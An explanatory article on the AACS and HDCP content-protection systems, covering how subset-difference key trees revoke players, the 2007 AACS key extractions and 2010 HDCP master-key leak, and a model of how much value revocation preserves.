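# The AACS and HDCP key disclosures and the revocation of secrets built into devices

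## What are AACS and HDCP, and why must every player contain secret keys?

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) encrypts high-definition films on Blu-ray discs and on HD DVD, a discontinued rival format. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts picture and sound on the cable between a player and a screen. Eight companies back AACS, including Disney, Warner Bros., Sony and Intel. Intel developed HDCP. Both systems are meant to let people watch a film at home without being able to copy it.

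Both also depend on secret keys inside devices that anyone can buy, and both had an important key leak. In 2007, members of the public spread a key that could decrypt every AACS disc then on sale. In September 2010, someone anonymously published the HDCP master key. The authorities could partly repair the damage from the first leak, but not from the second.

Each system has its own licensing body. AACS LA runs AACS, issuing keys to manufacturers and deciding which to revoke. Digital Content Protection LLC (DCP LLC), which describes itself in *About DCP* as a wholly owned subsidiary of Intel, runs HDCP. A company that wants to build a player or a television gets keys by signing a licence and promising to keep the keys confidential.

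### Keys and signatures

Encryption scrambles data so that it looks like noise, and the right person can unscramble it. The procedure, called a cipher, can be public. The key is a secret number that sets how the cipher scrambles the data. Anyone without the key has to try the possible keys one after another. A key of 40 bits (binary digits) has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which an ordinary computer can work through. Each further bit doubles the work, and the 128-bit keys of AACS have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

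Ciphers of this kind use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, a private one that the owner keeps secret and a public one that the owner can give to anyone. Only the private key can decrypt what someone encrypts with the public key. The owner can also sign a message digitally by using the private key to compute a number from it. Anyone with the public key can then check that the number matches the message and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed.

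Signatures are useful here because a device can check them without holding a secret. AACS LA's technical specification, *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), requires every device to store AACS LA's public key in a way that resists tampering, but does not require the device to hide the key, since a pirate gains nothing by reading it. To decrypt a film, however, a device must hold secret keys.

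### From the disc to the screen

The studio encrypts the film on a Blu-ray disc with a title key, and the disc carries an encrypted copy of that key. To decrypt the title key, the player needs a media key, which it gets from the media key block (MKB), a table of data that AACS LA generates and the disc carries. The player uses one of the device keys built into it at the factory to compute a processing key, then decrypts one entry in the MKB with the processing key to get the media key. Every licensed player starts from its own device keys and arrives at the same media key, except for players that AACS LA has chosen to shut out.

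Before it can decrypt the title key, the player must combine the media key with a volume identifier, a number that the factory records on the disc in a form that home disc burners cannot reproduce. Without this step, people could copy the whole disc bit by bit onto a blank one and play the copy.

The film is now unencrypted video inside the player, and HDCP takes over from AACS. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP Specification* (2023) covers only the path from the player outward, through a tree of cables and devices.

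The player sends the screen a random number and its own key selection vector (KSV), a public 40-bit identifier, and the screen replies with its KSV. Each device also holds forty secret 56-bit numbers. Each adds up a selection of its own secrets and gets the same shared number, which never crosses the cable. The screen must then return a short value derived from that number. The first version of the specification, from Digital Content Protection (2000), allowed it 100 milliseconds. If the value matches the player's own result and the screen's KSV is not on a list of revoked devices, the player encrypts each frame and the screen decrypts it. The player repeats the comparison about every two seconds while the film plays, so nobody can swap the television for an unlicensed recorder unnoticed. An October 2007 review by the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, warned that the screen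 will probably stay black when the check fails.

A player bought in 2006 must be able to play a disc pressed in 2011 without an internet connection. Everything it needs for decryption must therefore be on the disc or in the player, and anyone can buy both. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, call such a device a stateless receiver. It cannot be relied on to remember earlier messages, so it has to work from the current message, which for a disc player is the disc, and from whatever was built into it at the factory.

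In this use of cryptography, the recipient may also be the adversary, because a customer who has paid to watch the film must not get hold of the key. Encryption usually protects two parties who trust each other from an eavesdropper. Public-key methods do not solve the problem, because the player would still have to contain a private key to decrypt the film. An online connection does not solve it entirely either, since a server can refuse to send a key to a suspect machine, but any key it does send ends up in the customer's hands. Only the difficulty of extracting the key protects it from the player's owner, whether the manufacturer has hidden it in a chip or, for a software player on a personal computer, in deliberately obscure code.

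Naor and colleagues assumed that some devices' keys would be exposed through reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) or sloppy manufacturing. An authority can respond by revoking an issued key, which means making it stop working for future content or future connections. Revocation cannot change discs that people already own. Because a stateless receiver cannot fetch a list of bad keys, the revocation has to arrive with the content.

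### How the DVD system failed

The designers of AACS knew how badly its predecessor, the Content Scramble System (CSS), had fared. Matsushita and Toshiba presented CSS to the film studios in 1996, and the studios adopted it and began selling DVDs early the next year, according to the federal court's findings in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y. 2000).

CSS already had a form of revocation. As the computer scientist Touretzky (2001), in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*, explained to a California court, each DVD held 409 copies of its disc key, every copy encrypted under a different player key. The disc key opened the title keys, and these opened the film. Different products had different player keys, so if one leaked, the studios could stop using it on new discs. (Court papers on both sides call the player keys "master keys".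 They were not master keys in the stricter sense of an authority's secret from which it can make valid keys for any device.)

In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms took apart a licensed player and found the cipher and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that copied DVDs onto a hard drive in unencrypted form. Its key came from a software player made by Xing. John Hoy, president of the body that licenses CSS, established this with a test he described under oath in *Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy* (2000). The film that DeCSS copied would not play when he blanked out the disc's entry for the Xing key, but it played when he blanked out all the other entries.

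The studios then dropped the Xing key from new discs, so players that relied on it could no longer play new films. This made little difference because the cipher itself had been broken by then. On October 28, 1999, a programmer named Frank Stevenson posted a method for working out all 400 or so player keys from a single known one, in five to ten minutes on an ordinary PC. Two days later he posted an attack that needed no player key at all. Each disc carried a check value that let a player confirm it had recovered the right disc key, and an attacker could use the same value to test guesses. Trying every 40-bit key would have taken up to 2⁴⁰ guesses. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes an attack that took only about 2²⁵ steps, some 33,000 times fewer, and recovered a disc key in under 18 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium III.

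Export restrictions partly explain the short key. Hoy pointed out that when CSS was designed, the United States and many other industrial countries banned the export of anything stronger. Those bans did not excuse the weak cipher, whose secrecy had kept outside experts from finding its flaws before millions of discs depended on it.

CSS would have had too few keys even with a sound cipher. In *Next-Gen DVD Encryption*, a CITP blog post written when the AACS specifications came out in 2005, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten called blacklisting in CSS "essentially useless" because many players shared each identity, and revoking it would have broken them all. The studios were, however, willing to revoke a shared key at least once, in the Xing episode, but Xing's player was software, which a user can replace far more cheaply than a hardware player. It is doubtful that they would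 have done the same to a popular model from a large manufacturer.

AACS replaced the secret cipher with a published one, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and lengthened the keys to 128 bits. It also supports about two billion device numbers, enough for each to belong to one machine or at most a few. AACS LA can exclude any of these numbers through the MKB on new discs, and a tree of keys keeps the MKB small even when the excluded players are scattered. AACS LA's rules do allow several devices to share one set of device keys, so excluding one device can still exclude others, though on a smaller scale than before.

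HDCP, which is older than AACS, gave every device its own set of forty keys from the start. DCP LLC decides which devices are no longer valid and signs a list of their KSVs, and players check the signature with DCP LLC's public key. The list travels in a system renewability message. *System Renewability Message Transport* (2021), from the American television standards body ATSC, defines a way to send this message with a broadcast. But HDCP used its own cipher and 56-bit secrets, and the sum that two devices use to compute their shared number turned out to be too simple.

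The two kinds of revocation also work differently. A revoked AACS player fails because it can no longer compute the media key, whatever its owner does to it. A revoked HDCP screen can still do its calculations, but the player finds the screen's KSV on a revocation list and stops sending the picture. This works only if the player has a recent list and enforces it.

### What a leak costs

A leaked title key does the least damage because it decrypts only one film, though the authority cannot change the copies already sold.

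Extracting one player's device keys does more damage, because they can open every AACS disc on sale that does not already exclude that player. AACS LA can revoke the keys on later discs, but only if it finds out which player they belong to. Felten doubted that revocation would do much against copying, because a pirate who extracts a set of keys and never releases them gives AACS LA nothing to blacklist and can go on decrypting new films indefinitely. He thought revocation could keep unlicensed manufacturers out of the market, because customers would shun a player that stopped working with new discs.

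The AACS key disclosed in 2007 was a processing key, not a title key or a device key. Players compute a processing key from their device keys and use it to derive the media key, and a very large group of players could compute this one. A commenter under Felten's post, signing as Cypherpunk, had warned that until AACS LA revoked a player, pirates could publish a key from the top of the tree without revealing which player it came from, because every player shared it. Such a key opens a great many discs, but it cannot produce keys for a new device, and AACS LA could stop using it on later discs without knowing its source.

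The worst loss is that of the authority's own secret, which it uses to make everyone else's keys. The HDCP key disclosed in 2010 was a true master key of this kind. Anyone who has it can compute a working set of forty secrets for any valid KSV. If DCP LLC revoked a forged device, the forger could make another with a new KSV. There are about 138 billion possible KSVs, since each must have twenty ones and twenty zeros.

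Switching to a new master key was not a realistic fix either. The cryptographer Paul Kocher told Lawton, in *The High Def Security Crack*, that as long as people keep the televisions they already own, every set-top box has to support the broken version of HDCP, and an attacker can always trick a box that has a better version into falling back on the broken one.

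## How can AACS shut out one player without touching the others?

Every AACS disc has to deliver the media key to all licensed players, including those not yet built, but keep it from the few that AACS LA has revoked. Because the players are stateless receivers, AACS LA cannot change their keys after they are made. It controls only the secrets put into each player at the factory and the encrypted copies of the media key put into the MKB.

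*A Security Analysis of Some Physical Content Distribution Systems* (Sui, 2008) starts from two simple schemes, neither of which works with large numbers of players.

If each player had a single key of its own, the disc would need a separately encrypted copy of the media key for every player that AACS LA still allows. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) gives each player a 31-bit number, which leaves room for 2³¹ players, or about 2.1 billion. Each encrypted copy takes 16 bytes, so copies for all of them would fill 34 GB. One layer of a standard Blu-ray disc holds 25 or 27 GB, according to the Blu-ray volume of AACS LA's specification (2019), and the disc has to hold the film as well.

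Suppose instead that every possible group of players has its own key. The disc then needs only one copy of the media key, encrypted for exactly the group that AACS LA wants to serve. But each player must store a key for every group it belongs to, and with n players there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such groups. Each player would need 128 keys if there were eight players, and about 550 billion if there were forty.

A workable scheme between these extremes needs a limited collection of groups. AACS LA must be able to form any set of allowed players by combining a few groups, and each player must be able to get the keys to its own groups from a short list of secrets. Naor and colleagues found two such collections by placing the players at the ends of a branching tree. Their simpler method gives one key to each complete branch. In a tree of 2³¹ players, each player then stores only 32 keys, but shutting out 10,000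 players can take about 177,000 encrypted copies of the media key. AACS uses the other method, subset difference, which needs about 12,500 copies on average.

### A tree with eight players

In a simple example, eight players are the leaves of the tree, numbered 8 to 15, and the other nodes only group them.

```
                  1
        2                   3
   4         5         6         7
8    9    10   11   12   13   14   15
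```

In this method, a group is all the players below one node except those at or below a second node further down. The notation (1, 15) means every player below node 1 except player 15, and (2, 9) means every player below node 2 except player 9, which leaves players 8, 10 and 11. Each group has its own processing key. AACS LA puts one entry in the MKB for each group it wants to serve, containing the media key encrypted with that group's processing key.

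AACS LA never assigns leaf 15 to a real player and treats it as revoked from the start. This gives AACS LA a group to encrypt to before it has revoked any real players. The table shows how the MKB grows as AACS LA revokes two real players.

| Revoked leaves | Groups in the MKB | Players in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | (1, 15) | 8 to 14 |
| 9, 15 | (2, 9) and (3, 15) | 8, 10, 11; and 12, 13, 14 |
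| 9, 12, 15 | (2, 9), (6, 12) and (7, 15) | 8, 10, 11; 13; and 14 |

At first a single entry serves all seven players. When AACS LA revokes player 9, no single group contains exactly the other six players, so it splits the tree at the root and excludes one leaf from each half. When it then revokes player 12, it leaves the left half unchanged and splits the right half again. The remaining five players all recover the same media key and work as before.

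A player finds its entry by comparing its position in the tree with the groups in the MKB. A position is the path down from the root, with 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. Player 8 is at 000, node 2 at 0 and leaf 9 at 001. Player 8 belongs to (2, 9) because its path begins with 0 but not with 001. If none of the groups fits, the player must treat itself as revoked by AACS LA. The manufacturer decides what the player does next, and AACS LA gives the example of showing a diagnostic code for a service technician.

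### Why player 8 needs only six keys

Even in this small tree, player 8 belongs to 16 groups. It could store a separate key for each group here, but not in a large tree, where each player belongs to about four times as many groups as there are players. Sui calculated that in a tree of 2³¹ players, each player would need more than 100 GB of secure storage. Naor and colleagues avoided this by making most keys computable from others.

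AACS LA first chooses a random secret for each node above the leaves. It uses node 1's secret to compute a device key for each of the two nodes below, then uses those keys to compute device keys for the four nodes below them, and so on down to the leaves. It repeats this process from every other node above the leaves, using that node's own secret. Leaf 9 therefore has three unrelated device keys, one computed from each of the secrets for nodes 1, 2 and 4. The processing key for the group (2, 9) comes from the leaf 9 device key computed from node 2's secret.

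To move down one step, the player uses a device key to decrypt three consecutive public numbers with the AES cipher, then combines each result with the original number. The three outputs are the device key for the left child, the processing key for the current node and the device key for the right child. Anyone with a device key can therefore compute all the keys below it in the same family. Going back up would mean working out an AES key from its output, which nobody knows how to do.

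Player 8 receives the device keys of the nodes that branch off its own path:

- in the family of node 1, the keys for nodes 3, 5 and 9;
- in the family of node 2, the keys for nodes 5 and 9;
- in the family of node 4, the key for node 9.

Player 8 does not get the key for its own leaf or for any node above it. To play a disc with the group (1, 15), it uses its stored key for node 3 to compute the key for node 7, then the key for leaf 15, and then the processing key. For a disc with the group (2, 9), it already has the right device key and only has to compute the processing key.

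Player 9 cannot play that second disc. In node 2's family it has the keys for nodes 5 and 8, and neither leads to the key for leaf 9. The disc's other entry is for the group (3, 15), whose processing key belongs to node 3's family. Player 9 has no keys from that family because it is not below node 3. So almost every other player can compute the key that excludes a given player.

Pooling keys does not help revoked players either. On the disc that excludes both 9 and 12, player 9 cannot compute the key for (2, 9), and player 12 has no keys from node 2's family to contribute. Likewise, player 12 cannot compute the key for (6, 12), and player 9 has no keys from node 6's family. Neither player is below node 7. Naor and colleagues proved that, provided the ciphers are sound, the owners of all revoked players learn nothing about the message even if they combine their keys.

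Content Protection for Recordable Media (CPRM), the system for recordable discs that preceded AACS, could not always revoke one player without shutting out others. Its designers arranged keys in a table and gave each player one key from every column. To revoke a player, they stopped using all of its keys. Thousands of other players might share any one of those keys, but most of them could still use their keys from other columns. The more players were revoked, the more likely an innocent player was to lose all of its keys. Subset difference never shuts out an innocent player in this way, however many others AACS LA revokes.

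### What it costs

To find the groups for a set of revoked players, AACS LA can work up from the bottom of the tree. It picks two revoked leaves whose lowest common ancestor has no other revoked leaves below it. On each of the two branches under that ancestor, it forms a group of all the players except those at the revoked leaf, unless the branch contains only that leaf. It then treats the ancestor as a single revoked leaf and repeats the procedure.

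Each round reduces the number of revoked leaves by one and adds at most two groups. When one revoked leaf remains, AACS LA adds at most one more group to cover the rest of the tree. The total for r revoked players is therefore at most 2(r − 1) + 1, or 2r − 1. In the eight-player tree, revoking only the players at leaves 12 and 15 takes the maximum of three groups, which are (1, 3), (6, 12) and (7, 15).

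The average is much lower. Naor and colleagues proved that a random set of revoked players needs no more than 1.38r groups on average, and their simulations gave about 1.25r. AACS LA uses a figure of 1.28. None of these formulas depends on the number of players still allowed, so AACS LA can license another hundred million players without making the MKB larger.

Revoked players that are next to each other in the tree need even fewer entries, because one group can exclude a whole branch. If a manufacturer's players all have neighbouring leaves, AACS LA can shut out the entire product line with about as many entries as it needs for a single player. Naor and colleagues gave this as one reason their method could revoke up to 250,000 players in the 3 MB that DVD-Audio discs set aside for the purpose, compared with about 10,000 using CPRM's method.

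The number of keys in each player grows with the size of the tree. Player 8 stores three keys from the family of node 1, two from that of node 2 and one from that of node 4. In a tree of N players, the same pattern gives 1 + 2 + … + log₂N keys, or ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N. Naor and colleagues add one more key for the case in which nobody is revoked, but AACS does not need it because of the reserved leaf. For 2³¹ players, the sum is 496 keys, or about 8 kB.

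AACS players hold only about half that many keys. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) gives the number as 253 but doesn't explain it. A reader worked out the reason in a comment on *AACS* (2007), a post on the computer security blog Freedom to Tinker. AACS applies the method only in the lowest 22 levels of the tree, and 22 × 23 / 2 is 253. The top nine levels only divide the tree into 2⁹, or 512, separate trees, each with about 4.2 million leaves and its own reserved leaf. Finney (2007) gave the same account to a cryptography mailing list in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*. It is also consistent with a remark in an appendix to the AACS specification that the keys for large subtrees are usually not in use.

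Splitting the tree this way means each player stores 243 fewer keys, but an MKB needs at least 512 entries instead of one. The blog post reported that all discs on sale in early 2007 listed the same 512 processing keys, and that each player could compute exactly one of them. Finney thought that only one of the 512 trees was in use at the time. The other 511 entries would then have been for future players, which must also be able to play old discs.

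Disc space is no obstacle to revoking players. The figures above give the size of an MKB that revokes 10,000 players scattered at random. Each entry takes 21 bytes, 5 to identify the group and 16 for the encrypted media key. At 1.28 entries per revoked player, the entries take 10,000 × 1.28 × 21 bytes, or about 269 kB. The 512 reserved leaves also count as revoked and bring the total to about 283 kB. In the worst case it would be 431 kB. The MKB also contains a signature, an index and some revocation lists, and a Blu-ray disc carries it twice, but all of this takes up a tiny fraction of the disc's 25 GB. AACS LA also requires players to handle MKBs of more than a megabyte, which is enough for about 37,000 scattered revocations.

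### From the device key to the film

Once a player has found its group, it computes four keys in turn. In the table, D(k, x) means decrypting x with the key k using AES, and ⊕ means exclusive or, which combines two numbers of equal length bit by bit.

| Key | How the player computes it | Where the other input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Processing key P | D(device key, s) ⊕ s | s is a public constant |
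| Media key M | D(P, C) ⊕ g | C is the group's entry in the MKB; g identifies the group |
| Volume key V | D(M, I) ⊕ I | I is the disc's volume identifier |
| Title key T | D(V, E) | E is the encrypted title key on the disc |

The player can also use the MKB to check that it has the correct media key, which must decrypt one record to data beginning with the fixed digits 0123456789ABCDEF. The player must verify AACS LA's signature on the whole MKB and stop if the signature is wrong.

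A pirate cannot get around a revocation by using an older MKB with a new disc. The older MKB would yield an older media key, but the factory encrypted the new disc's title key with a volume key derived from the new media key.

Set-top players must take an additional step. Their device keys give them only a precursor of the media key, which they must combine with a number called the key conversion data, stored elsewhere on the disc. AACS LA requires this for any player that is not PC-based and does not get regular key updates. The aim is to stop a pirate from taking device keys out of one type of player and using them directly in another. In slides for a 2007 talk, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained that ordinary PC drives did not read the key conversion data, and perhaps could not, so keys from a hardware player would be of no direct use in a PC program.

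### Revoking drives and player software

On a PC, the disc drive and the player software are separate products, often from different companies. The software decrypts the disc, but it depends on the drive to read the volume identifier. AACS therefore makes the two identify themselves to each other first, and AACS LA can revoke either one by a method that doesn't use the tree.

The drive and the software (which AACS calls the "host") each hold a private key and a certificate. The certificate, signed by AACS LA, contains an identification number and the matching public key. Each side sends the other its certificate and a fresh random number. Each then signs the random number it received, which proves that it has the private key and is not replaying an old exchange. They then exchange further values and use them to compute a temporary shared key. The drive uses this key to attach a check value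 to the volume identifier, so the software can tell whether the identifier was altered in transit.

Before accepting a certificate, the drive checks its number against a list of revoked hosts, and the host checks its number against a list of revoked drives. Both lists arrive in the MKB, signed by AACS LA. Each 8-byte entry covers a single number or a run of up to 65,536 consecutive numbers. Drives need to store only the first 32 kB of the host list, or about 4,000 entries.

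A drive must keep the newest list of revoked hosts it has seen and use it even with older discs. If AACS LA revokes a player program's certificate and the user then inserts a newly released film carrying the updated list, the drive will from then on refuse to give the program the volume identifier of any disc, including those that played the day before. Revoking device keys through the MKB cannot have this effect on old discs.

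AACS LA can also revoke discs, for instance if somebody has fraudulently obtained its signature for a pirated edition. It requires players to store a list of revoked content, much as drives store the host list, and to refuse any disc on the list.

Host revocation is easier to get around than the tree. It mainly protects the volume identifier, which is not a strong secret because the factory may use the same one for every copy of a film. According to Finney, people had already found volume identifiers by listening in on the USB cable between drive and computer or by altering the drive's built-in software, and had published them in online databases. Sui also found flaws in the exchange between drive and host, including one that let an attacker relay messages between them, and proposed a corrected version.

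### What revocation cannot do

Freedom to Tinker (2007) noted that a player can still play its old discs after AACS LA revokes its device keys. A pirate who has those keys can play them too. Finney pointed out that new releases may need weeks or even months of lead time. Until discs with the new MKB reach the shops, the revoked keys can open each new film, including those already at the factory.

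The tree's precision also depends on each player having its own leaf, which is largely true of hardware. With software players, Finney reported, people believed that all copies of a program counted as one device. AACS LA therefore cannot revoke only the copy a pirate took the keys from, and has to shut out every customer who uses the program. It can accept this because the software company can send out an update with new device keys, which AACS LA asks to be as seamless as possible for the customer. But the pirate can also install the update and look for the new keys in it.

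AACS LA cannot tell which leaf to exclude if all it has is a leaked processing key. In the eight-player tree, all seven players in the group (1, 15) can compute that group's processing key. If someone publishes it, AACS LA can replace (1, 15) on new discs with the groups (1, 3) and (3, 15), which cover the same seven players but use two different processing keys. The published key cannot decrypt those discs. But whoever leaked it still has a working set of device keys and can compute one of the replacements as soon as a new disc comes out. To stop that person, AACS LA must find out which player the device keys came from, a separate problem called traitor tracing.

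The tree does not protect AACS LA's own secrets. Someone has to keep the roughly 2³¹ random secrets from which all the device keys are derived. Sui put their total size at some 32 GB and noted that a licensing body could avoid storing them by computing them all from a single key. Anyone who stole the secrets or that key could produce every player's device keys, and AACS LA would have no leaf to revoke in response. Sui described the authority in such systems as a single point of failure and worked out a public-key version in which whoever prepares the MKBs would need no secret keys.

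## Which AACS keys were extracted in 2007, and did revocation contain the damage?

The first AACS discs went on sale in April 2006. By the end of February 2007, people had extracted title keys, a processing key and device keys from licensed player programs on ordinary PCs. In May 2007 AACS LA stopped the published keys from working on new discs. By then a commercial copying program could open the new discs with a key that its maker had not published.

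### From one film to every film

The first extraction began when a programmer using the name muslix64 could not play a film he had bought because his high-definition monitor lacked HDCP. In an interview quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), he said that this had made him mad.

His diary, hosted by Stanford University (2006), records what followed. On December 17, 2006, he made a video called "AACS is Unbreakable", which showed his program decrypting a film. He put the program online three days later. On December 26 he announced it on Doom9, a forum about copying and converting DVDs, and noted in his diary that people didn't believe it.

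The program, BackupHDDVD, followed the published AACS specification and needed the user to supply a key. muslix64 had found his title keys in the memory of a PC. A software player has to put the title key there to decrypt the film, and the PC's owner can inspect that memory. On December 21 he found a volume key the same way, which was more convenient because a volume key decrypts every title key on a disc.

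Either kind of key opened only one film, so somebody had to get hold of each new disc, extract its key and publish it. People did this quickly. In January 2007 a commenter on Freedom to Tinker wrote that keys for around 46 films had been published. According to a short history at Stanford University, *Serenity* was the first decrypted HD DVD film available to the public.

On February 11, 2007, another Doom9 member, arnezami, published a processing key extracted from a player program. Princeton CITP explained that a programmer could use the key to build a player or copier that treated all current discs as if they were unencrypted, without waiting for a separate key to each film.

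Thirteen days later, a member called ATARI Vampire found a device key for WinDVD 8, Corel's player software, as henrypijames (2007) reported in *AACS Device Key Found*. Unlike a processing key, a player's device keys keep working until AACS LA excludes that player. In early March, someone published the private key that PowerDVD, a rival program, used to identify itself to disc drives.

These hobbyists worked in the open and gave their results away, but SlySoft, a company in Antigua, did neither. On February 19 it announced AnyDVD HD, a program that removed AACS from HD DVDs in a few clicks. One of its lead developers said in *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (2007) that its method had little in common with the hobbyists' discoveries, but the company did not explain the method.

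### Why one processing key was enough

Any one group's processing key can recover a disc's media key. Every disc in early 2007 used the same groups, because AACS LA had not yet revoked any real players. The published key therefore worked on every disc, even if each film had a different media key.

AACS LA could have limited the damage by using different groups on different discs, as Freedom to Tinker pointed out. In the eight-player tree, it could reach the same seven players through the single group (1, 15), the pair (1, 3) and (3, 15), or the pair (1, 7) and (7, 15). If AACS LA had divided the films equally among these arrangements, the key for (1, 15) would have opened only a third of them, and the MKBs on the rest would have needed just one extra entry each.

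A commenter worked out that the real trees offered more choice, with 22 different processing keys for each reserved leaf, one for each level of its tree. Felten could not explain why AACS LA had left these options unused. Another commenter guessed that the industry was still getting its production process to work and had started with the simplest features.

Felten and Finney disagreed about how much the published key revealed about its source. Felten concluded that it narrowed the source to about 0.2% of all possible players, since every disc listed 512 processing keys, one for each separate tree. If Finney was right that only one tree was in use, every player could compute the key, so it gave no clue to its source.

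Felten's 0.2% is a share of the player numbers AACS LA could issue, not of the players people owned. Calculating the share of players owned would require AACS LA's records of the numbers it had issued. The distinction made little practical difference here, because the hobbyists discussed their methods in public and AACS LA could read which programs they were using.

The processing key did not decrypt a film by itself. A program also needed the disc's volume identifier, which drives were supposed to release only to licensed software. Finney considered this a real obstacle for typical users, despite the online databases.

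In April 2007, Doom9 members found a way to read volume identifiers with the HD DVD drive sold for Microsoft's Xbox 360 console, according to *HD DVD Blu-ray protection in question after attacks*. They altered the drive's built-in software so that it no longer required a certificate. AACS LA could not undo this with a new list of revoked hosts, since the altered drive did not check the list. CDRinfo quoted AACS LA spokesman Michael Ayers as saying that the organisation was investigating.

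### A hundred days to replace the keys

In February, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) wrote in *More AACS Cracking* that the interesting thing to watch would be how well the two disc formats recovered.

| Date | Event | Days from arnezami's post |
|---|---|---|
| December 26, 2006 | muslix64 announces BackupHDDVD | 47 before |
| February 11, 2007 | arnezami publishes the processing key | 0 |
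| February 24 | WinDVD device key appears | 13 |
| April 6 | Corel issues an updated WinDVD | 54 |
| April 16 | AACS LA announces that it has expired the old keys | 64 |
| May 17 | SlySoft's program opens the new discs | 95 |
| May 22 | The new discs go on sale | 100 |
| May 23 | Someone posts the next processing key | 101 |

Before AACS LA could exclude the old WinDVD, Corel had to give its customers a new version with new keys. It also had to reorganise the program. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained that attackers could otherwise have found the new keys by repeating their earlier analysis. The studios reportedly postponed some discs while they waited. One commenter doubted that rewriting the software took so long and blamed slow coordination among studios, software companies, disc factories and AACS LA.

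AACS LA announced in April that it had acted with the manufacturers to "expire" (revoke) the keys, and it told customers to update their players online. The manufacturers could check that customers were updating before the new discs came out. Corel warned that anyone who skipped the free update would be unable to play high-definition discs. EFF quoted the *Los Angeles Times* reporter Jon Healey, who called the process "a blunt instrument" because it affected every user of WinDVD and PowerDVD, whether or not they had traded pirated films.

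The licence also slowed revocation. J. Alex Halderman, who wrote about AACS with Felten, reported in Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* that manufacturers were entitled to ninety days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. Notice given on the day of arnezami's post would have expired on May 12, only ten days before the discs went on sale on May 22. If manufacturers received their full notice before the sale date, AACS LA must have given it by February 21, within ten days of the leak. Halderman thought AACS LA might negotiate a shorter notice period, but that making the discs and shipping them to shops would still take at least several weeks.

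A later version of the licence gives manufacturers a financial reason to keep keys safe and accept revocation. Under AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), a company owes $8 million for a material breach of the rules if its products fail to protect the system's security. If the company had thirty days to fix the breach but did not, and the breach leads to revocation, it can halve the bill by consenting to the revocation instead of taking it to arbitration. A company that fixes its breach in time must still pay the actual cost of any resulting revocation, including new keys for other licensees. AACS LA says it offers the discount because avoiding delay reduces the damage.

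Revocation worked as designed on the keys it targeted. Halderman wrote that customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the published keys could not open them. But on May 17, five days before the official release, SlySoft updated its program to copy the discs. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that people had already used it successfully on an early copy of the *Matrix* trilogy.

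Halderman thought SlySoft had extracted a key from another player and kept it secret. SlySoft had no need to use its own key and risk losing it while the published keys worked, so it switched only once AACS LA had revoked them. AACS LA could work out which player the new key came from and revoke that key too, but Halderman expected another ninety days' notice, during which every disc in the shops could still be copied.

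The next processing key became public the day after the new discs went on sale. Someone calling themselves BtCB posted it in the comments on Freedom to Tinker, according to HITB's *New AACS "fix" hacked in a day* (2007). The key drew little notice for a week. Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reported it on May 30 and credited Doom9.

Doom9 members treated the new key as opening the whole new generation of discs, so AACS LA had apparently still not varied the groups from disc to disc. In February, Princeton CITP had predicted that later processing keys would open only one disc or a few at most, which would have been true if the groups had varied.

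### How much could revocation save?

Felten published a mathematical model of this contest on Freedom to Tinker in January 2007, before any of these revocations. He called the revenue studios would earn if nobody could defeat AACS, minus what they would earn if AACS had no effect, the marginal value of protection. The model measures success by estimating what fraction of that value studios keep.

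Felten assumed that studios release discs at a steady rate and that the value of protecting each disc falls exponentially after release. He called the time scale of this decline L, the disc's commercial lifetime. If L is twelve weeks, about 63% of the value comes in the first twelve weeks. He also assumed a single attacker, who extracts keys from a new player every C weeks on average, at random times. Once the attacker uses those keys, all existing discs lose their remaining value, but AACS LA can revoke the keys to protect future discs.

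His result was that studios keep approximately C/(C + L) of the value. The formula is easiest to understand as a race. Take one dollar of the value of protecting a disc. It arrives at some random time after release, L weeks later on average, and the studio gets it only if it arrives before the next successful attack. Sales then happen at a rate of 1/L and attacks at a rate of 1/C, so the chance that the sale comes first is

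(1/L) / (1/L + 1/C) = C / (C + L).

If attackers need three weeks per player and a disc's commercial lifetime is twelve weeks, the studios keep 3/15, or 20%. If the two periods are equal, sales and attacks are equally likely to come first, and the studios keep 50%. For the studios to keep 80% with a twelve-week lifetime, AACS LA would need players that took attackers 48 weeks on average to break.

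An attacker can do slightly better by waiting. Someone who finds a new key the day after a revocation gains little from using it immediately, because hardly any new discs have come out yet. Felten found that the attacker should hold the key until a "release window" has passed. If C is three weeks, L is twelve weeks, and the attacker has no other keys in reserve, waiting about two and a half weeks after each revocation would cut the studios' share from 20% to about 18%, so the simple formula is a good approximation.

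Felten said he had no good data for C or L. He guessed that attackers would need weeks (C) and that discs would keep their value for months (L), which would be bad for AACS. One commenter thought he had overestimated L, because no film on *Billboard*'s list of the ten best-selling DVDs had been there for more than five weeks, which suggested an L of two or three weeks. If C is three weeks, reducing L to three weeks raises the studios' share from 20% to 50%. Another commenter thought that a disc kept most of its value until shortly before the film was shown on television.

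AACS LA may sometimes do better to leave a key unrevoked even when it knows the key is compromised. An earlier Freedom to Tinker post describes an attacker who keeps a set of device keys private and publishes only a few title keys each week. If AACS LA revokes the device keys, the attacker has no more reason to hide them and may publish them, which would let anyone decrypt every older disc. AACS LA might therefore prefer to tolerate a slow leak, and a clever attacker would keep the leak just small enough for that. AACS LA did not face this choice with WinDVD in 2007 because the WinDVD keys were already public.

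### Objections to the model, and the record of 2007

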